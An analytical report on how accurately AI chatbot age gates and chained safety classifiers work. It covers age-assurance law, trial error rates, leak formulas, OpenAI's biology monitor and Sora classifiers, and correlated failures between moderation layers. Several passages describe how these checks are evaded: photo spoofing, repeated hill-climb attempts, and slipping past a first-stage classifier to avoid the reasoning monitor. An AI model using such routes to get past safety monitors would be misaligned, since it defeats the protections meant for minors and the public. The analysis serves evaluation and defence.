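Many teenagers could be left without parental controls. Golin told Engadget that most parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find and use. The same article cites a Cybersafety Research Center report on four social media platforms, which found that 51 of 86 safety features either didn't work as described or were difficult to use. ChatGPT's parental controls depend on linked accounts, and Common Sense Media notes that a teenager can unlink at any time. Parents might be more likely to use a flag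 built into the device because they would see it during setup, but they would still have to turn it on.

OpenAI treats parental controls as an addition to age prediction. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, turn off voice mode and receive some safety alerts, while the automatic protections are supposed to cover teenagers whether or not a parent is involved. That is a reasonable case for having both, especially for teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested. But if such a teenager gave an adult birthdate, only the age prediction model can put them under the strict rules.

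## The case for gates with certified error rates

Regulators, standards bodies and testing firms mostly take a position between the companies that run age gates and the critics who oppose them. They would let a gate set the rules if tests show that its error rates are below a limit and similar across groups of people. This requirement would force companies like OpenAI to produce the error rates that child-safety groups have been asking for. Current rules in Britain and Australia impose only part of this requirement.

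### Age checks under British and Australian law

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that publish pornography must use age checks so that children are "not normally able to encounter" it, in the words of Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*. The duty also covers certain generative AI tools, according to Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online*. The check has to be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, which means meeting four criteria. The law firm Bristows explains them in Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026):

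- *technically accurate*: it determines ages correctly in laboratory tests
- *robust*: it also does so in unexpected or real-world conditions
- *reliable*: it gives similar results for similar inputs
- *fair*: it avoids bias and discrimination

Roblox's average error of 1.4 years bears only on the first criterion. The child who passed as an adult by holding up a photograph of Kurt Cobain exposed a failure of robustness that a laboratory test on honest users would miss.

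Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists seven methods that can be highly effective at checking age, including face age estimation, photo ID and credit card checks. It rules out asking users to state their age. The list doesn't include predicting age from a user's general behaviour, which is the method ChatGPT's gate uses.

Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator repeated the four criteria in a joint statement. The statement doesn't explain how to assess them, as PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety Act actually means* points out. Without a number for "accurate" or "fair", two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same gate.

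Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, published guidance on those steps three months earlier. It encourages platforms to combine several methods when someone creates an account, in a "successive validation or waterfall approach", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Under 16 social media ban*. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner adopted social media minimum age regulatory guidance* reports that platforms must also keep records, continue to improve their checks and tell users how to appeal.

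However, platforms don't have to prove that their technology is accurate. The guidance expects "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age but sets no legally enforceable accuracy standard, according to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*. A platform could therefore comply by running a sensible process, even if nobody knows its error rate.

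### The international standard

In December 2025, the international standards organisation ISO published a common framework for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). Its contents list includes clauses on two measures that matter for certification. Classification accuracy is how often a system puts people on the correct side of an age limit, and outcome error parity compares errors between groups. The standard also covers *practice statements*, in which the companies that provide age checks and the services that rely on them describe how their systems work.

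*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) summarises several expectations from the final draft, which its testers worked from. Systems that estimate age should state how uncertain each estimate is. Developers should evaluate performance across ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds, and services should consider the likely error rate before using an estimate to decide who is eligible.

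Companies can already be certified to ISO 27566, the age assurance standard. Veratad, an age-check provider, was among the first, after an independent assessment of its accuracy, privacy, security and risk management. But Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard* (2026) describes the standard as a framework, not a technical specification. The parts on age-check methods and performance measurement are still in development, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*. Until they appear, a certificate is probably better evidence that a company manages its errors than that its error rate is below a particular level.

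### What the Australian trial found

The most detailed public evidence on how well such gates work comes from Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial. The government commissioned it, and the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British body that tested Roblox's models, ran it in 2025. The trial covered 48 providers of age verification, age estimation, parental controls and related tools. Testers tried the software in laboratories and schools, interviewed providers and used mystery shoppers. Providers then saw the provisional results and could correct errors, according to the timetable on the trial's website.

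The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) mainly concludes that age checks can work in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". But the testers caution that they did not assess compliance with the law or with international standards. They also did not set out to confirm that every product works as claimed, and they left the acceptable level of accuracy to policy makers, so the trial did not certify anyone.

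The face age estimation tests used about 28,000 images and covered 13 providers. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The testers also counted how often people of each age passed a gate set at 13 or at 16, with these results:

| True age | Passed the 13+ gate | Passed the 16+ gate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 44.8% at 10, 46.9% at 11, 62.9% at 12 | 25.2% |
| 13 | 76.4% | 38.3% |
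| 14 | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| 17 | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| 19 and over | 99.6% | 93.7% at 19, 96.0% at 20, 98.6% from 21 |

The 16+ gate let through nearly three in four 15-year-olds and turned away 14% of 16-year-olds. These figures somewhat overstate the technology's accuracy, because the testers left out two providers that did consistently badly at this gate. The testers' benchmark for certification was 95% accuracy, which the 13+ gate reached only for people aged 16 and over.

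The testers describe these results more favourably than the data support. They write that a 13+ gate reliably rejects 11- and 12-year-olds, but their table shows about half of the 11-year-olds and most of the 12-year-olds getting through. They also write that the 16+ gate wrongly rejects 8.5% of 16-year-olds, but the table shows 13.9%.

The main result for an 18+ gate like ChatGPT's is that most systems accepted at least 92% of adults when the cutoff was an estimated age of 19. This figure doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds they accepted.

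A gate's small average error can also hide much larger errors for some groups and individuals. Persona, which checks ages for Roblox and OpenAI, had an average error of 0.86 years in one group of test subjects and 3.31 years in another. In preliminary school tests, software repeatedly estimated that children as young as 15 were in their 20s and 30s, according to an ABC report in RNZ's *Six months out from social media ban* (2025).

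### Whether the errors were comparable between groups

Across all systems, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for people with the darkest skin, who accounted for only about a tenth of the tests. The testers considered whether this gap was acceptable under IEEE 2089.1, an engineering standard with a 1% limit on differences between groups, but found it unclear what the 1% is a percentage of. Instead, they adapted the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for detecting discrimination in employment, and accepted any group whose average error was between 0.80 and 1.25 times the overall average. The ratio for people with the darkest skin was 1.11, so the systems passed.

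This is a weak test of fairness for a gate, because an average error doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. Software could overestimate ages in one group and underestimate them in another by the same amount. More minors would then pass as adults in the first group, and more adults would be classed as minors in the second, yet the average errors would be identical. The testers suggested comparing false positive rates, or how often systems wrongly accept people, by skin tone. They observed more false positives among darker-skinned people and those aged 16 to 20.

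The evidence on Indigenous Australians is weaker still. The testers found no statistically significant sign that face age estimation performed worse for this group, but described the samples as inadequate. A small sample can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't support the trial's headline finding that systems performed broadly consistently across groups, "including Indigenous populations". Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian's analysis of the trial's data found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

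Critics had already objected to how the organisers presented the results. John Pane, chair of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about the preliminary report and press release, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released*.

### Successive checks

No single method works well for everyone, so eSafety and the trial's testers both favour using several in succession. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025) gives an example:

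1. The service infers the user's age from information such as device settings or how long an email address has existed.
2. If the result is unclear or close to the age limit, the service estimates the user's age from their face.
3. If that is also inconclusive, the service asks for an identity document.

Many of the systems in the trial would not rely on a face estimate that fell within two years of the age limit. Most people should finish at the first or second step, so far fewer have to show a document than under a universal ID check. This partly answers the privacy objection to age gates. It also helps people without ID, provided an earlier step can establish whether they are over the age limit.

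Successive checking is an escalation chain, so if a 15-year-old's account looks convincingly adult at the first step, no later check can correct the mistake. ChatGPT's appeal route doesn't find these minors either, because it only corrects the accounts of adults misclassified as minors.

The testers call successive checking "technically viable and operationally effective", but they tested only the individual methods, not a complete chain in operation. They assessed successive checking from providers' statements, interviews and simulated user journeys. Most providers in the trial offered just one method.

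The testers also didn't measure how complete chains perform for different groups. Few providers reported checking whether some groups have to go through extra steps more often than others. The testers warned that this could happen if the thresholds for moving someone to the next step are poorly calibrated. The service using the checks often chooses those thresholds and which methods to turn on, so two services could buy the same certified components and end up with different error rates.

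### Why a certified error rate may not hold in a chain

Even if every step has a certified error rate, the later steps handle a different population from the one used to certify them. The first step removes the easy cases, so a larger share of the people who reach the next step are close to the age limit.

Suppose a tester runs a 16+ face check on 1,000 people who are old enough to pass: 100 aged 16, 100 aged 17 and 800 aged 21 or over. At the trial's error rates, the check would wrongly reject about 34 of them, or 3.4%. Suppose a service then adds an inference step that clears 760 of the oldest group and nobody else. The face check now runs on only the remaining 240 people and wrongly rejects about 23 of them, or 9.6%, which is nearly triple the earlier rate even though the software is the same.

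The whole chain still wrongly rejects fewer people than the face check alone, 23 instead of 34, but it would be a mistake to expect the certified 3.4% at the second step. The inference step also changes which minors reach the face check. If it correctly identifies most children under 13, the minors who remain are mainly older, and in the trial the 16+ gate passed most of the 14- and 15-year-olds it checked.

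The document check gets the hardest cases, the people neither earlier step could place. They are probably more likely than average to look young for their age, to lack valid ID or to be trying to deceive the system. Some will try repeatedly, changing their stated age or device settings until they get through, which the testers call a hill-climb attack. Providers told the testers that they limit attempts and hide the reasons for a failure. Without such defences, an error rate measured on one attempt would understate a determined teenager's chance of passing.

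### Age decisions and moderation decisions

The British, Australian and ISO texts all focus on the age decision. Ofcom wants a check to determine correctly whether a user is a child. Australian law addresses whether someone under 16 holds an account. The ISO standard covers "age-related eligibility decisions", such as whether a person may buy alcohol or enter a venue. None of the three defines its goal by the error rate of a moderation decision that a second classifier makes afterwards.

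Certifying a gate's error rate makes sense for a pornography site, where a child who gets past the gate can see everything. The gate's miss rate is then close to the leak rate of the whole service, so certifying the gate nearly certifies the service. ChatGPT's age gate instead determines which policy applies to a user, and even a flawless gate would not have prevented the failures that the Youth AI Safety Institute found in the teen protections.

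Different gates need different certified error limits, because a gate that unlocks erotica has to be more accurate than one that only adds protections for teenagers.

Defenders of certification can reply that a regulator can't test every use. One face check may serve a wine shop, a game and a chatbot, each with its own rules, and a company may change its moderation model soon after a test. Certifying the shared component at least gives all of these services a known error rate to start from. BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) explains that the ISO standard takes a similar approach by separating the decision about eligibility from the method that supports it.

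That is a good reason for regulators not to run all the tests themselves, but the services should still test. A company that operates both the gate and the downstream classifier can measure how often the whole cascade goes wrong, and a regulator could require it to publish the result. Australian platforms already have to be able to show eSafety that their steps were reasonable. The ISO standard also provides for practice statements from services that rely on age checks, and these could include the service's leak rate and over-block rate.

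## How much of a gate's error reaches the final decision

A gate that misses 12% of minors might raise a service's leak rate by 12 percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on how much the standard rules differ from the strict ones. A company can calculate the effect if it knows the gate's error rates and how the downstream classifier performs under each set of rules.

### The leak formula

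Consider all the requests that minors make for content the strict rules forbid. Three numbers determine what share of these requests succeeds:

- *m*: the share of minors whom the gate misses
- *s*: the leak rate among minors whom the gate catches, who have the strict rules
- *a*: the leak rate among missed minors, who have the standard rules

If caught and missed minors make such requests equally often, the leak rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of *s* and *a*:

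total leak = (1 − *m*) × *s* + *m* × *a*

Rearranging the terms gives:

total leak = *s* + *m* × (*a* − *s*)

The first term, *s*, is what would leak even with a perfect gate. The second is what the gate's errors add, and it grows with the gap between the two sets of rules. If the rules were the same, even a gate that missed every minor would add nothing to the leak.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 1% and *a* is 20%. The two miss rates in the table below come from actual gates. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes an image classifier that missed 2.14% of realistic images of children, and Keegan cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of 12% for ChatGPT's age gate.

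| Share of minors missed (*m*) | Total leak if *a* = 20% | Total leak if *a* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.14% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 12% | 3.3% | 12.9% |

The last column is for content that the standard rules permit outright, so every request from a missed minor succeeds.

With *a* at 20%, the gate accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.4% leak at the lower miss rate, and 2.3 points of the 3.3% leak at the higher one. The gate becomes the larger source of leaks once it misses more than about 5.3% of minors.

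An *s* of 1% is plausible but possibly optimistic. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the main model showed one for 1.09% of the prompts. But 77% of the prompts produced a safe picture, so the safety system had nothing to stop. For the remaining prompts, the rate was 4.7%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier image generator failed on 2.9% of prompts from human red-teamers (people hired to break the safeguards) and 6.8% of prompts meant to reflect real use. None of these figures is specific to the rules for minors.

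If *s* were 5% instead of 1%, the total leak at *m* = 12% would rise from 3.3% to 6.8%, but the gate's contribution would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 points. The gate matters less when the downstream classifier is leaky, because the minors the gate catches are poorly protected too.

### What determines the gap

The value of *a* depends mostly on what the standard rules allow. Let *w* be the share of the forbidden requests that would be fine if an adult made them. A missed minor gets all of that content. The remaining requests break both sets of rules, and if the downstream classifier enforces both equally well, a share *s* of them leaks. Then:

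*a* = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

The gate's contribution becomes *m* × *w* × (1 − *s*), which is nearly *m* × *w* when *s* is small. If *a* is 20%, *w* is about 19%, which means that roughly one in five requests forbidden to minors is for something adults may have.

For sexual content involving children, which OpenAI forbids to everyone, *w* is zero, so a gate's mistakes about the account holder's age make no difference. For erotica under OpenAI's planned adult mode, *w* would have been 100%, so a gate that missed 12% of minors would have let through about 13% of their requests.

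The assumption that the classifier works equally well under both rule sets may be wrong, since moderators in the FlexGuard tests performed differently under strict and loose definitions of harm. Requests from minors whom the gate misses may also be unusually easy or hard for the downstream classifier to recognise. A company should therefore measure *a* directly on those requests.

Halving each of the three numbers in turn gives some idea of where a company should put its effort. Starting from a total leak of 3.3%:

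| Change | Total leak |
|---|---|
| Halve the gate's miss rate, from 12% to 6% | 2.1% |
| Halve the leak rate under the strict rules, from 1% to 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Halve the leak rate among missed minors, from 20% to 10% | 2.1% |

In this example, applying more of the teen protections to everyone helps minors about as much as halving the gate's errors. It may be much easier, but adults lose some content unless the added protections are ones they would hardly notice.

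Choosing *m* also requires care. A miss rate measured only on teenagers who gave adult birthdates overstates the share of all minors who are missed, because ChatGPT's gate doesn't have to find minors who didn't give one. But teenagers who lie about their age may be more interested in the forbidden content. If the missed 12% made twice as many such requests as other minors, they would account for 21% of the requests, and the total leak would be 5.1% instead of 3.3%.

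### The same calculation for misplaced adults

For adults, consider all requests for content that the standard rules allow. Let *p* be the share of adults whom the gate misplaces, *b* the share of requests that the downstream classifier wrongly blocks under the standard rules, and *k* the share it blocks for misplaced adults under the strict rules. Then:

total over-block = (1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × *k*

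The gate adds *p* × (*k* − *b*) to the total over-block rate. If *b* is 1%, *k* is 20% and the gate misplaces 10% of adults (*p*), all assumed figures, the total is 2.9%, of which 1.9 points come from the gate.

Improving the downstream classifier doesn't reduce this contribution and may well increase it. If a misplaced adult asks for a violent scene that only adults may have, a classifier that correctly enforces the strict rules will refuse. As it gets better at protecting teenagers, it will also refuse misplaced adults more reliably.

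If appeals restore the standard rules for half of the misplaced adults, *p* falls from 10% to 5% and the total over-block rate falls to about 2.0%. These figures leave out the requests blocked before the appeal and the effort of making one. *m* has no comparable correction, because missed minors have little reason to appeal.

### Chains in which recalls multiply

When the standard rules permit content outright, the leak formula simplifies to:

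total leak = 1 − (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*)

The gate's recall is 1 − *m* and the downstream classifier's recall under the strict rules is 1 − *s*, so the cascade stops only (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) of the content that only the strict rules forbid. For this content, misses compound in a policy switch just as they do in an escalation chain, even though the switch's gate blocks nothing.

If two stages each miss 10% of forbidden content and fail independently, a filter chain leaks 1% of it and an escalation chain leaks 19%. A policy switch whose gate misses 10% and whose strict rules leak 10% leaks between 10% and 19%, depending on how much the standard rules allow.

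OpenAI's biology monitor is a real escalation chain. OpenAI described it in the 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do research and operate websites. A fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it contains dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, and whether the user may see it. OpenAI published these results:

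| Stage | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the recalls gives a combined recall of 80.4%, so about 20% of dangerous content would go undetected. The topical classifier accounts for 4 of those 20 points and the reasoning monitor for the other 16. Even a perfect reasoning monitor could not raise the combined recall above 96%.

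This 80% figure is only illustrative, because OpenAI tested the two stages on different material. It tested the topical classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult cases labelled by biology experts, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor's recall on typical dangerous requests could be much higher. The topical classifier's recall could be higher for openly dangerous requests, which are obviously about biology, and lower for requests that attackers disguise.

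OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flags isn't about biology, but the reasoning monitor can clear those cases. False alarms from the reasoning monitor are more serious because they can block legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledges.

An attacker who fools the topical classifier in OpenAI's two-stage monitor never faces the reasoning monitor. OpenAI's claim that anyone seeking hazardous content would have to get past the model's own refusals "and all layers of system protection" is therefore misleading as a description of the two-stage monitor. But the monitor checks the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer as well as the user's messages, so a disguised question may get through at first and still trigger the classifier when the answer discusses biology openly.

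OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 and reprinted these figures without testing it again. Attacks on GPT-5 suggest the monitor can do considerably better than 80%. Red-teamers with biology backgrounds reported 46 possible ways around the safeguards, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development. The monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate exercise, it would have blocked 58 of 60 sampled attacks, and OpenAI attributed the other two to grading errors.

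The model also acts as a filter, because it refuses many requests itself. On difficult prompts written by biology experts, ChatGPT agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without the monitor. If the monitor missed 20% of the remaining 12.1%, and the model and monitor failed independently, only 2.4% of all responses would be unsafe and get through.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o image generation, adding a second filter increased false alarms. With red-team prompts, adding the chat model's refusals to the image system's own blocks reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the extra layer changed both rates by only 0.3 points.

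### Sora's under-18 classifier

The 2.14% miss rate comes from a classifier that OpenAI built for the first version of Sora. In December 2024, OpenAI published the following counts from a test on nearly 5,000 images:

| Image shows | Images | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
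| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

The classifier was supposed to flag only realistic children, because OpenAI allowed non-sexual cartoons and drawings of children. Fictitious children accounted for 323 of the 366 images it wrongly flagged.

The system card's accuracy figures for the two groups of adults appear to be swapped. It lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but its counts imply about 97.4% and 99.3%. The listed figure makes the error rate for realistic adults look less than a third as high as the counts imply.

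Sora used the classifier in two ways. If an uploaded image seemed to show a real child, Sora blocked the request to turn it into a video. If a text prompt seemed to describe someone under 18, Sora applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. A false alarm about an upload therefore blocked the request whatever the video was about (*k* = 100%), while a false alarm about a text prompt blocked only content that would have passed the usual thresholds but failed the stricter ones. The published test covers only images, so the classifier's error rate on text is unknown.

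#### The effect of the base rate

The leak formula counts only minors and the over-block formula counts only adults, so neither includes the base rate. Precision does depend on the base rate, as it did for the fabric screener.

In OpenAI's test, more than half of the realistic people were children, and 97.7% of those the classifier flagged were children. Suppose that only 1% of the people in users' uploads are children. Out of 10,000 people, 100 would be children, and the classifier would flag about 98 of them. It would also flag about 260 of the 9,900 adults. Only about 27% of the people it flagged would then be children, down from 97.7% in the test.

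With these error rates, adults outnumber children among the flagged people if fewer than about 2.6% of the people depicted are children. OpenAI has not published the actual share. It would probably be much higher in a family photo app than in a tool for making advertisements, so the classifier's precision could differ greatly between the two.

#### The GPT-4o version

In March 2025, OpenAI adapted the classifier for GPT-4o's image generator. The new version sorted uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. Pictures showing both an adult and a child went in the child group. OpenAI tuned the classifier to put doubtful cases in that group too, and at launch users could not edit photographs classified this way.

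The new classifier recognised 97% of photorealistic children but only 77.6% of photorealistic adults. It overlooked about 1% of realistic people, so it must have labelled nearly all of the misclassified adults as children. That is roughly one adult in five, compared with one in 38 for the Sora classifier. If 1% of the people in users' uploads were children, fewer than 5% of the real people it labelled as children would be children.

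The cautious tuning doesn't seem to have caught more children, since the Sora classifier had caught 97.9% of them. But OpenAI tested the two versions on different images, and a set with many young-looking adults would make the newer classifier look worse. It also doesn't say how it chose the adults, so the one-in-five figure may not apply to ordinary uploads.

### Labels that last

The total leak rate is an average over requests, so it doesn't show whether many minors each see a little forbidden content or a few see a lot. That depends on how long the gate's verdict lasts.

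Suppose every minor makes ten risky requests, with *m* at 12%, *s* at 1% and *a* at 20%. If the gate labels each account once and keeps the label, a caught minor's chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A missed minor's chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%. The average over all minors is 19%.

If the gate instead judged each request independently, each request would have a 3.28% chance of leaking. Every minor would then have a 28% chance (1 − 0.9672¹⁰) of at least one leak in ten requests.

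| After ten risky requests | At least one leak | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting label, caught minor | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| Lasting label, missed minor | 89.3% | 2.0 |
| Lasting label, all minors | 19% | 0.33 |
| Fresh judgment each time, all minors | 28% | 0.33 |

A lasting label therefore spreads the same number of leaks over fewer minors. The 12% of minors the gate misses see 73% of the leaked content, and each of them sees 20 times as much as a caught minor. The contrast is greater if the standard rules permit the content outright. In that case, about 20% of minors see at least one leak with a lasting label, compared with 75% under fresh judgments, but the missed minors with a lasting label succeed on all ten requests.

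Which pattern is worse depends on the type of harm. If a single exposure does most of the damage, as a graphic video might, it is better for fewer minors to be exposed at all. Repetition matters more for extreme dieting advice or a romantic role play that continues for weeks, so a lasting label is probably worse in those cases. A company that reports only the average leak rate would report the same figure for both patterns.

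ChatGPT's gate falls between these two extremes, because it can update its prediction as an account builds up history. Suppose each month it found a quarter of the minors it was still missing (an invented rate). The miss rate would fall from 12% to about 2.1% after six months, and the total leak from 3.3% to 1.4%. In practice the improvement would probably slow, because the minors still missed would be those whose accounts looked most adult.

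Some wrong labels may last much longer. OpenAI doesn't show the age verification option in the settings of an account it already identifies as adult, so a minor mislabeled as an adult may have to wait for a new prediction. Verification ends age prediction for an account, so the gate won't correct the label if a teenager persuades an older sibling to complete the check or starts using a parent's verified account.

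An image gate judges each upload separately, but its judgments across requests are not necessarily independent. Someone who reuses a photograph will probably get the same verdict, and a child who looks old in one picture may look old in others. For that child, the effect is almost the same as a lasting label, even though the gate stores no information about them.

### Tracing errors to the first stage

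All these calculations assume a company can tell which stage caused a leak. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, tried to do this for a cascade of three text classifiers. The first decides whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, the second decides whether the tweet has a target, and if so, the third decides whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. If the first classifier judges an offensive tweet harmless, the other two never run.

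Ren and colleagues first scored each classifier separately, on tweets that belonged at its stage. For instance, they tested the second only on tweets that really were offensive. They then ran the whole cascade on 1,321 tweets, passing each classifier's output to the next, and counted a result as correct only if every level was right. The cascade got 71.7% of the tweets right, and they attribute 19.6% of the errors to the first stage.

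That share seems too low given their other results. The cascade got about 374 tweets wrong, and 19.6% of 374 is about 73. If the first classifier had made only 73 errors, its accuracy would have been about 94%. But its macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for offensive and harmless tweets, was about 0.77 on the same set. The set had twice as many harmless tweets as offensive ones, so that score implies an accuracy of roughly 80%.

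One possible explanation is that 19.6% is the share of all tweets that the first classifier got wrong. That classifier would then have caused about 259 of the 374 errors, or 69%. Perfect second and third classifiers would eliminate only about 31% of the cascade's errors, rather than the roughly 80% implied by the published reading, and most of the possible improvement would have to come from the first classifier.

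## Whether the two classifiers fail on the same cases

The 1% leak calculated above for two filters that each miss 10% assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both miss exactly the same items, 10% gets through and the second filter adds nothing. The filters' separate error rates don't show how often they miss the same items. Two stages have *correlated failure* when they err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

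Safety engineers call the use of several protective layers *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several imperfect safety techniques would all fail only once in ten billion cases. The calculation multiplies their failure rates, so it holds only if the failures are independent.

### Why difficulty alone creates dependence

For any two stages, the chance that both miss a harmful item is:

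P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the stages fail independently. It is positive if the second stage does worse on items the first one missed than on items the first one caught, and negative if it does better. To compare pairs of stages with different error rates, researchers often rescale the covariance to a correlation, φ (phi). A φ of 0 means no association, and a φ of 1 means the stages miss exactly the same items. For two stages that each miss 10%, a φ of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%.

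Two classifiers' failures can be correlated even if their developers shared nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write programs for the same task and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Their model allows some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programs that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs. If their failures were independent, the rate would be the square of the average θ. The actual rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

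Suppose a moderation model fails on 1% of easy cases, which make up 90% of all cases, and on 30% of hard cases, which make up the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A second model has the same failure rates, and within each group the two fail independently.

- Multiplying the overall rates predicts a joint failure rate of 3.9% × 3.9%, or 0.15%.
- The true rate is 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (30%)², or 0.91%.

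The true rate of joint failure is six times the predicted rate, and 99% of the joint failures are hard cases. When the first model fails, the case is probably hard, so the second model's chance of failing rises from 3.9% to 23%.

The effect reverses if the models tend to fail on different cases. If each failed on 30% of its own hard tenth of cases, and the two tenths didn't overlap, the joint failure rate would be 0.07%, lower than independence predicts. A second layer is therefore most useful if it rarely fails on the cases where the first layer often does.

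### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

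Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but with the limited precision the program used, the comparison gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Programs from both universities shared faults, so having the same teacher doesn't explain the overlap.

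Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom work and not their method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, says the method includes strict rules to isolate the teams, a controlled channel for all communication and, where practical, deliberate differences in algorithms, languages and tools. It rests on what he calls a "fundamental conjecture" that independent work will greatly reduce identical faults.

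In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programmers were isolated in the same way as those at UCLA, and that some worked 3,000 miles apart. They also point out that the UCLA group counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't show that programs fail independently. A NASA study of 20 other programs also rejected independence, and its team included one of the critics.

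Knight and Leveson had stronger evidence than their critics, because they had measured coincident failures and the critics had not. Their conclusion was also narrower than the critics suggested. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one program, and they warned against reliability estimates that depend on that assumption, but they didn't claim that N-version programming was useless.

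A recent repeat of the experiment with AI systems as the programmers supports both parts of that position. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with a prediction of 115. Majority voting still helped, although the correlation between failures reduced its benefit. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three failed on an average of 131.

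The agents wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. According to a calculation in Shape of Code, each language had between 424 and 426 joint failures, which suggests that the same few inputs were hard in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

### How moderation models come to share mistakes

Moderation models can have much more in common than those students did. Many are modified versions of general language models. *PAM* (2025) lists several, including Llama Guard 2, built on Meta's Llama 3, and ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2. If a company builds both its gate and its downstream classifier on the same language model, both may inherit the same weaknesses, such as misreading teenage slang.

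Shared labels have a similar effect. HarmBench trains its classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded. Two classifiers trained this way would tend to learn GPT-4's mistakes, even if they have different base models. Human labels can cause the same problem if one team labels the data for both stages using the same guidelines.

A defect in the input can affect both classifiers, however they were trained. A dark, blurred photograph makes it harder both to estimate someone's age and to see what they are doing.

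Finally, some cases are borderline under any reasonable policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested moderation models on rules from real platforms and found that they often missed unsafe intent in nuanced or borderline cases. These are the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and they would still be hard with a different base model or different labels.

### Correlated errors between language models

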